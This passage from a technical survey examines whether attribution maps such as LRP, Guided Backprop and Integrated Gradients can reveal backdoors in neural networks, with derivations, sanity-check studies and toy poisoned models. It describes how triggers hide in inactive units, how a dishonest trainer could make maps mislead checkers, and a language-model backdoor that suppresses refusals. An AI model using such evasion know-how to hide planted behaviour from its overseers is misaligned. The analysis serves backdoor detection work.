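Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ · Rⱼ/zⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ, and therefore cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

where the sums run over the active units. This is the backpropagation formula for the gradient. At the logit, c is f_c/f_c = 1, which is also where backpropagation starts. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the layer above and gets no relevance, just as a gradient stops there. At the pixels, the result is

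Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f_c/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues prove a more general version, in which LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinear function φ with the ratio φ(z)/z and multiplies the final result by the input. The slope and the ratio are the same for a ReLU but very different for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that equals ½ at zero. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25 and its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids, because a few features received nearly all the relevance.

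For most of the image networks that people check for backdoors, basic LRP provides no information beyond gradient times input and has the same problems with black pixels and saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids the saturation problem, but in their example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the basic rule assigns x no relevance because the ReLU is off and the whole output comes from a bias.

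### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

Most users choose other rules, partly because the basic one divides by zⱼ. If positive and negative contributions almost cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares can become enormous. In a network that uses the basic rule throughout, the danger is smaller than it looks, because a ReLU unit with a tiny output usually has a tiny relevance as well. But maps can still be very noisy. The three common alternatives are:

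- Epsilon: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ
- Gamma: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ
- Alpha-beta: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/Σₖzₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z⁻ does the same for negative contributions, and the sums over k run over all the inputs of unit j. For the unit with a relevance of 2 and contributions of 6, 2 and −6, the rules give:

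| Rule | Input of 6 | Input of 2 | Input of −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The epsilon rule does not fully conserve relevance. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), ε absorbs relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory. The value of ε varies widely in practice. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses 0.001, which does little more than prevent division by zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 and gets maps that still resemble gradient times input but are smoother. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the pixels.

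The gamma rule keeps negative contributions but gives them less weight than positive ones, and the alpha-beta rule lets the user set the two weights directly. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp, "nice-looking" maps, but appearance is a weak reason to choose a setting when the purpose is to find out whether a model is safe. With β = 0 the rule ignores negative contributions, so, like Guided Backprop, it misses a sticker that works by suppressing a unit.

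The sign of β in the alpha-beta rule differs between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) keeps that convention. β = −1 in this convention is equivalent to β = 1 in other later papers.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The choice of rule may look arbitrary. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) supplies a derivation for some of them. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations below it, finds a root, which is a set of activations ãᵢ for which that relevance would be zero, and credits each input with its part of the difference:

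share of input i = ∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ · (aᵢ − ãᵢ)

Suppose that Rⱼ = c·ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ), where c is a positive constant. One way to reach a root is to shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction t and leave the others alone. The unit reaches zero when t = Σᵢzᵢⱼ / Σᵢzᵢⱼ⁺. An input with a positive weight has then changed by t·aᵢ, and its share is

c · wᵢⱼ · t · aᵢ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The derivation treats c as constant, which is only approximately true below the top layers. The proofs also assume that no bias is positive, since a unit with a positive bias can be active without any positive input to receive its relevance.

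*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) lists several other roots and the rules they lead to, including a root for the gamma rule, which becomes the β = 0 rule as γ grows. The nearest root gives a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to wᵢⱼ², regardless of the input's value. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore explains the assumptions behind a rule, but the user still has to choose which rule to use.

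For a checker, the most useful products of this theory may be the rules for the first layer. The squared-weight rule can give a black pixel a non-zero score. Another rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, l and h, and replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ by

xᵢwᵢⱼ − l·wᵢⱼ⁺ − h·wᵢⱼ⁻

For a black pixel with xᵢ = l = 0, this leaves −h·wᵢⱼ⁻, which is positive if the weight is negative. So a black sticker can show up in the map if its darkness helped activate a unit.

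### Which rule for which layer

LRP's developers usually advise combining rules: the basic rule near the output, epsilon in the middle, gamma or another rule that favours positive contributions in the lower layers, and a special rule at the pixels. Negative contributions near the output help to separate one class from another, so they are worth keeping. In the lower layers, slopes fluctuate from pixel to pixel, and favouring positive contributions smooths the map. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* followed this pattern for classifiers of tissue images, using the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

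*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such combinations reflect a model's behaviour better than any single rule, but it assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers instead. A reader who knows only that a map was made with LRP therefore knows little about how it was computed. Anyone comparing a suspect model with reference models must use the same rules in the same layers of each, and should choose them before seeing the suspect's maps.

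### LRP for transformers

The rules so far share relevance according to fixed weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also multiplies activations by each other. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention layers compute three tables from them, called queries Q, keys K and values V. The layer then mixes the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and O = AV

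A holds the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other, and d is the length of a query. Since both A and V depend on the input, it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance of O between them.

Researchers worked around the problem at first. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP only to rank heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and stopped propagating relevance before it reached the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that two components of a transformer seriously break conservation for gradient times input, and proposed better rules for them. The resulting method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance of O to V.

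Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that CP-LRP ignores the path through the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. It propagates the attention weights' half back through the softmax with a Taylor approximation, then divides it between Q and K. The difference could matter for a trigger word that works by drawing attention away from the rest of a sentence, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to that effect.

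*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to run such a method, using one modified backward pass and a multiplication by the input. Implementation details still need checking. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the ordinary layers between them.

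Two newer papers extend LRP. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds attribution for the position of each token. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which follows the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch already records for backpropagation. Users should therefore not have to write new rules for every new kind of layer.

### The dispute over axioms

Yang and colleagues left LRP out of BackX, their benchmark of attribution maps on backdoored networks, arguing that LRP fails basic axioms such as completeness and implementation invariance. BackX therefore provides no evidence on how well LRP finds triggers.

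The complaint about completeness is only partly right. Conservation in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation makes the scores add up to the output, which amounts to completeness if the baseline's output is zero. The epsilon rule doesn't conserve the total, and neither does the basic rule when biases absorb relevance, but other versions conserve it exactly. Yang and colleagues also included plain gradients, which aren't complete either.

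The complaint about implementation invariance is more serious. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network f from above with another that subtracts the 1 at an earlier point:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1, and the basic rule gives these scores for (x₁, x₂):

| Treatment of biases | Scores in f | Scores in g | Total |
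|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Kept in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

The basic rule conserves relevance here only if the biases are left out, and then the two networks get different maps. With the biases included, it gives gradient times input, which is the same for both networks but adds up to twice the output.

Rules that favour positive contributions can go further wrong. Take two pixels that are never negative, and a network that computes

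h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁) and y = h₁ − h₂

The output always equals x₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 gives all the relevance to h₁, which passes 0.75 to pixel x₁ and 0.25 to pixel x₂, even though x₁ has no effect on the output.

AttnLRP has a similar problem with products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the halving rule gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also reports a test on handwritten digits with two simplified attention networks that had the same weights but multiplied in a different order. The networks computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients. Standard transformers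 have a softmax between the two products, which prevents the same simple regrouping.

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same backdoors, so a difference between their maps can't be evidence of a backdoor, and a checker who treats it as evidence will raise a false alarm. A dishonest trainer could also add paths that cancel out, as h₁ and h₂ partly do, to spread relevance over harmless parts of the image.

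The case for LRP rests on its conservation property and its performance. *XAI for Transformers* stresses that LRP applies conservation at every layer and even every unit, which is stricter than checking only the final sum. Researchers can therefore find and repair the component where an explanation fails.

You et al. compared methods on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews from two collections, SST and IMDB. They measured how well each map agreed with the effect of removing one word at a time. They also removed words in order of importance score, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest, and took the difference in how well the two orders preserved the model's output. Higher is better in every column.

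| Method | Agreement, SST | Agreement, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms but does far worse on the removal test. Removing single words is an imperfect test, because if either of two words is enough for the prediction, neither gets credit, and masked text may be unlike anything in the training data. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it is a reason not to leave a method out of a benchmark only because it fails the axioms.

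However, the results come from models that nobody had tried to disguise, so they are weak evidence of how well LRP would work on a model whose trainer expected it to be used. If an LRP map highlights a suspicious patch, the checker can cover the patch and see whether the output changes. That test depends only on the network's behaviour, so changing the network's internals without changing its behaviour won't affect the result.

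## Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

If the maps of a suspect model and a clean one look alike, the two networks may work in the same way, or the attribution method may give much the same map for any network. A checker can test for the second possibility beforehand by erasing what a network has learned and computing its maps again. If the maps hardly change, the method is no use for telling a poisoned model from a clean one, however good its maps look.

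### The two tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. In the weight test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer that produces the logits and working down to the first layer, and computed a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

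The main network was Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one (where every unit receives input from the whole layer below), trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps of the same image with three kinds of measure:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two maps agree on the order of the pixels, from lowest score to highest. They calculated it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
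- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each map.

Identical maps score 1 on all of these. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
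| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backprop | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed the weight test. *When Explanations Lie* later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps unchanged even when the early layers were random, which somewhat exaggerated the failures. Without the bug, Guided Backprop still fails when only the last layer is random.

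Integrated Gradients is a less clear case. In its maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network were randomised. The correlation between absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that even multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its structure visible. Absolute values helped some methods locate triggers in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, but using them to compare networks may hide most of the difference.

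The maps that changed least also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. A convolutional network can produce such a picture without learning anything. In a network with a single random 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a flat area and different at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient map.

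### Guided Backprop as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what Guided Backprop does in a network with random weights. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. For a patch y of the image, Guided Backprop adds up

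Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0]

where wᵢ is a filter, vᵢ is the weight from that filter's output to the logit, and the bracket is 1 if the filter is active and 0 if it isn't. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all point to the same side as y. When the method adds them up, their sideways parts cancel and what is left points along y. If all weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average term is

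(c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

With enough filters, Guided Backprop therefore redraws the patch, whichever logit it is supposed to explain. The plain gradient uses vᵢ instead of ReLU(vᵢ). Since vᵢ is as often negative as positive, the terms cancel and the map is noise. DeConvNet also gives noise here, because it includes the inactive filters and the filters then average to zero. With a max-pooling layer, DeConvNet redraws the image too, because the positions the layer records are mostly those of active units.

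Small filters are part of the reason Guided Backprop can produce a recognisable image from random weights. It produced a recognisable cat with 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels. A fully connected network, where each hidden unit has weights for the entire image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than 64 small filters did.

Guided Backprop recovers only part of the input image when the network is trained, because the filters respond to particular features, such as edges, and patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues tested this in VGG-16 by mixing trained and random layers. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. But when the convolutional layers were trained, randomising the dense layers above them, which turn features into classes, made almost no difference. Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the network, but mainly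 on the layers that detect features.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network called it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the maps from Guided Backprop and DeConvNet hardly changed. A Guided Backprop map would probably show a visible sticker used as a trigger because the sticker has edges, but it would probably show a harmless sticker for the same reason.

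### How relevance from different classes converges

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 fails for a different reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explain in *When Explanations Lie*. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative. The shares for one layer form a matrix Z, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices:

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙv

Here v is the starting relevance, which is zero except at the class being explained. Take a toy network with two units in each layer. The first unit always passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit passes on 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from two different classes gives:

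| Layers passed | Relevance from class A | Relevance from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference. After ten layers, it is about six millionths of what it was.

The general argument is geometric. The columns of a non-negative matrix are arrows that span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of those arrows, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows with every layer until it is practically a single direction c. The product then has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of c:

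C = cγᵀ, and therefore Cv = (γᵀv)·c

γᵀv is a single number, so the starting class can change only the map's overall size or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes any difference in size. The theorem applies to an infinite product and excludes some cases, such as columns at right angles to each other. In a real network the convergence is only approximate, and small convolutional filters slow it because they mix only neighbouring positions.

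Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the two units passed on (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.2, 1.2) instead, the difference between the classes would grow by a factor of 1.7 per layer. Gradients contain negative values and don't converge. The basic LRP rule, which in a ReLU network amounts to gradient times input, doesn't converge either.

Sixt and his co-authors measured convergence by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with pairs of random vectors, propagating each pair down, and calculating the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network. Nearly all the altered backward rules reached at least 0.99, including the popular LRP setting of α = 2 and β = 1. The exceptions were basic LRP and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative scores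 affect each other. Raising the settings to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

Using different LRP rules in different layers, as LRP's developers advise, only partly helps. With the basic rule in VGG-16's dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, the maps did change when the weights were randomized. But mostly the brightness of each region changed, while the details within it stayed the same. The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

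In the targeted dog-and-fish poisoning attack by Shafahi and colleagues that worked every time, only the last layer was trained, so a poisoned network and a clean one would share every other layer. LRP with β = 0 would give them practically the same map, even for the fish that only the poisoned network classifies as a dog.

Newer variants can have the same fault. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a version of LRP that splits the network into streams with non-negative weights. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the new maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The backward pass itself may retain some of the information that the maps lose. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the pass as a collection of paths from the output to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such collections. This distance separated trained from randomised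 networks even where their maps looked alike, so it might help a program that compares models, but not a person looking at the maps.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain the behaviour of Guided Backprop and LRP in the same way. Both methods remove negative terms as they work back from the output, which pulls the result at each layer towards that layer's activations and finally towards the image. Randomising the weights doesn't interfere with this. But when Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers, the maps lost much of their content. So the maps don't ignore the later layers altogether. They may respond to some changes there and miss others, and we can't assume that they would respond to a backdoor.

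### The objections of Binder and colleagues

Researchers soon began using the weight test to rank methods, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that this is a mistake. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP were clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding the regions that mattered, although Guided Backprop and LRP both score poorly on the weight test.

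They trace part of this gap to noise. Two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would score almost perfectly. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their success on the test.

The rest comes from what randomisation doesn't change. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the lake affect the output, so a good map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group at a unit in the next layer.

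Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. After one late layer of a ResNet was randomised, the logits were still strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was the correct result given how similar the logits were.

These are good reasons not to expect a completely different map, and not to prefer the method whose map changes most. Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, and they recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether it does.

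The strongest evidence against Guided Backprop and LRP with β = 0 also doesn't depend on random weights. *When Explanations Lie* used a trained VGG-16 to compare maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and LRP with β = 0 gave nearly the same map for both. Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and found that the maps differed far less for Guided Backprop and DeConvNet than for plain gradients. Such methods can still do well in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object and hiding it lowers the class score. They are much less useful for explaining why a network classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

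The choice of task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Training on different tasks probably changed the early layers, which Guided Backprop does depend on. Its maps might therefore change in response to a backdoor trained into the whole network, but not to one confined to the last few layers.

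### Running the test on a suspect model

The weight test needs only the model's weights and some ordinary images. It is worth running on the suspect itself, since the same LRP rules behaved differently on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Fix the attribution method, its settings and the class to explain for each image.
2. Copy the model, randomise the logit layer, and compute the maps again for the same classes. Continue downwards one layer at a time.
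3. Check at each stage that the logits have changed. If they haven't, the maps have no reason to.
4. Compare the maps using signed scores, and repeat everything with several sets of random weights.
5. On the untouched model, compare the maps for different classes.

The last step avoids most of Binder and colleagues' objections, because it involves no random network. It also costs very little.

The threshold for passing the test is less clear. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99, a threshold based on when people notice a difference between images. That is lenient here, since a method whose map has an SSIM of 0.98 would count as sensitive. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) points out that the order of the layers and the choice of similarity measure affect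 the result. It proposes one version of the test that averages out noise and another that doesn't need a similarity measure.

Several randomised copies of the network are better than one, because they show how much the result varies by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared a trained language model with 100 randomised copies and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The experiment used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations, but the same comparison would work for attribution maps.

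The label test is harder for a buyer to run because it requires training data and a new round of training. A buyer with the means to do this could run the test on a similar network, but would learn about the attribution method rather than the suspect network.

A method that fails the randomisation test is unsuitable for comparing models, but one that passes may still miss a backdoor. Randomising the logit layer reduces a classifier's accuracy to chance, while adding a backdoor changes very little of its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues trained four backdoored networks that scored between 91.4% and 93.7% on clean images, against 92.5% for a clean network. Accuracy doesn't measure how far the weights moved, but planting the backdoor may well have changed them much less than randomisation would. A map could therefore change when a whole layer is randomised but stay the same after the smaller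 change a backdoor makes.

A deliberately misleading map can also pass a weight-randomisation test. If a dishonest trainer adds the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret described, the gradient map shows a false pattern. That pattern comes from the weights, so randomising them will change it. A more demanding test would be to plant a known backdoor in a clean network and check whether its maps change by more than the maps of two clean networks differ from each other.

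## Why a map of an ordinary input can miss a planted behaviour

An attribution method can pass the weight test and still give identical maps for a poisoned network and a clean one. This can happen whenever the image doesn't set off the planted behaviour, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger usually has only such images. A two-pixel model shows why.

### An illustration with two pixels

The following models are an illustration, and nobody trained them. Each takes two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel x matters to the task, and t is a corner pixel that an attacker uses as the trigger. The clean model ignores the corner:

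f(x, t) = x

The poisoned model has an extra unit that switches on when the corner is brighter than 0.5:

f(x, t) = x + 10·ReLU(t − 0.5)

On the ordinary image (1, 0), both models output 1. On (1, 1), the clean model still outputs 1 and the poisoned one outputs 6. The methods give these scores for (x, t):

| Method | Clean model on (1, 0) | Poisoned model on (1, 0) | Poisoned model on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
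| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Basic LRP rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 10), and −5 for the bias |
| Guided Backprop | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |

On (1, 0), the extra unit receives −0.5 and outputs zero. Making the corner slightly brighter leaves the unit off, so the slope for t is zero. The basic LRP rule assigns no relevance to a unit whose output is zero, and Guided Backprop stops at a unit that is off. Integrated Gradients also gives t a score of zero, as it would in any model, because the corner is black in both the image and the baseline. Even at t = 0.3, the score is zero because the path from the baseline never reaches 0.5.

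On the input (1, 1), the unit receives 0.5 and adds 5 to the output, with a slope of 10. It is off for the first half of the Integrated Gradients path and on for the second, so its average slope is 5. The basic LRP rule gives the unit a relevance of 5, then assigns 10 to the pixel and −5 to the bias because they contribute 1 and −0.5 to the unit's total of 0.5. So all four methods point to the trigger, but only once the checker has an image that contains it.

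### Settings that reveal the trigger pixel

Three other choices do give the trigger pixel a score on the ordinary image (1, 0).

SmoothGrad adds noise, which pushes t above 0.5 in some copies. The score for t is 10 times the share of copies in which this happens. If the noise on t has a standard deviation of 0.25, the share averages 2.3% and the score about 0.23. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average score is about 1.6. With 50 copies and the lower noise level, there is roughly a one in three chance that no copy crosses the threshold and the map shows zero for t. The expected score is even lower at the noise levels Smilkov and colleagues recommended. It is 0.06 at 20% noise, and at 10% only about one copy in 3.5 million would switch the unit on.

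Integrated Gradients gives t a score of −5 if the baseline is (0, 1). The corner fades from white to black along the path, and the unit is on for the first half. The score is negative because the dark corner keeps the output low.

DeConvNet gives t a score of 10, because it ignores whether the unit was active.

None of these would reliably detect a planted behaviour in a network with millions of weights. A score of 0.23 stands out here only because the clean model gives the corner exactly zero. In a trained network, noise switches many ordinary units on and off, and nearly every pixel gets some score. Noise is also less likely to activate a larger trigger. If four pixels must all be brighter than 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 activates the trigger in about one copy in 3.7 million.

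The baseline for Integrated Gradients has to contain the trigger, or something close enough to activate the same unit. A white baseline works for a single white pixel but probably not for a patterned sticker that the checker has never seen. DeConvNet responds to every kind of inactive unit, so for a photograph of a dog it may draw traces of wheels and lettering as well as the trigger. It would also miss the trigger if the 10 in the poisoned model were −10, because it discards negative signals.

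### The inactive-unit argument

The same reasoning applies to larger ReLU networks. Suppose a group of units carries the backdoor, so that deleting them would remove it. If all of them are off for a particular image, they pass only zeros to the layers above, so deleting them would leave every other activation unchanged. It would also leave the backward pass unchanged, because these methods send nothing through a unit that is off. The map is therefore identical to the one the network would give without those units.

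This covers plain gradients, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and the usual LRP rules. An LRP rule that shares relevance by squared weights would be an exception if used in a hidden layer, because it doesn't depend on whether the units below are active. The condition is stronger for methods that run the network on other inputs. The units must be off along the whole path for Integrated Gradients, in every noisy copy for SmoothGrad, and in every altered image for occlusion, LIME or SHAP.

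The units that carry the backdoor don't affect the map of an ordinary input. A poisoned network's map may still differ from that of a separately trained clean network, because the poisoned training data may also have shifted weights elsewhere in the network.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, start from the same property of ReLU networks, that the weights attached to inactive units can be disregarded for any one input. Their experiment shows how much a network's behaviour can depend on whether the data contain the trigger. They trained a network to separate malicious from harmless internet traffic and planted a backdoor triggered by a value of 66 in the time-to-live field of a data packet's header. The real values ran from 62 to 64. The network recognised 91% of malicious records without the trigger and 5%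 with it.

They then computed gradient times input for every record that the network called harmless, and grouped records with similar scores. One group held 3,233 records, all with the value 66, and differed most from the main group in the time-to-live feature. The backdoor was easy to see, but only because 1% of the records carried the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it means a buyer who has only clean data can't use the method.

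### Whether real backdoors use separate units

Some early experiments support the premise that backdoors sit in units that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Gu and colleagues found units that responded to triggered inputs but hardly at all to clean ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same in a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses and a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern. They then deleted units from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean data, until accuracy had dropped by about 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

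This is good evidence that the backdoors relied on units that clean inputs barely use. It doesn't prove those units were completely off for every clean image, so a map might still contain a faint trace. The road-sign backdoor also partly survived. A checker can't count on the separation either, because Liu and colleagues built a second attack that forces clean and triggered inputs to use the same units.

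Later results are mixed. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) deleted units that were inactive on clean data, then briefly retrained the network on clean images. A backdoor of the kind Gu and colleagues introduced still worked 100% of the time on two image collections. This may not contradict *Fine-Pruning*, because they deleted only 20% of the units, whereas the backdoors in that paper failed only after 68 to 82% were gone.

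*ToxScreen* (2026) gives clearer evidence from language models. Deleting parts of the models damaged general ability more slowly than it removed a backdoor that suppresses refusals. But a backdoor that steers sentiment was spread at least as widely through the models as general ability, and it sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, also attributes the failure of pruning to triggers that share neurons with normal processing.

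When a backdoor shares units with ordinary features, the map of an ordinary image may reveal it. Take another toy model:

f(x, t) = ReLU(x + 5t)

This model gives the same outputs as the first poisoned model, 1 on (1, 0) and 6 on (1, 1), but its only unit is active for both inputs. On (1, 0), the plain gradient and Guided Backprop now give the trigger pixel a score of 5. Gradient times input, the basic LRP rule and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline still give it zero, because the pixel is black. So even when the unit is active, whether a map shows the trigger can depend on the method.

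The premise also fails for targeted poisoning, which has no trigger. In the dog-and-fish attack by Shafahi and colleagues, only the last layer was trained. Its logits have the form w·h(x) + b, where h(x) holds the values in the layer below. If poisoning changes the weights by Δw, the gradient of the logit changes by

Σₖ Δwₖ · ∂hₖ/∂x

for any image, including ordinary ones. The maps can therefore change everywhere, though perhaps by less than two clean networks differ. Nor does the change have to point to anything suspicious, since there is no sticker to find and the error may concern a single photograph that the buyer has never seen.

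### The impossibility theorems

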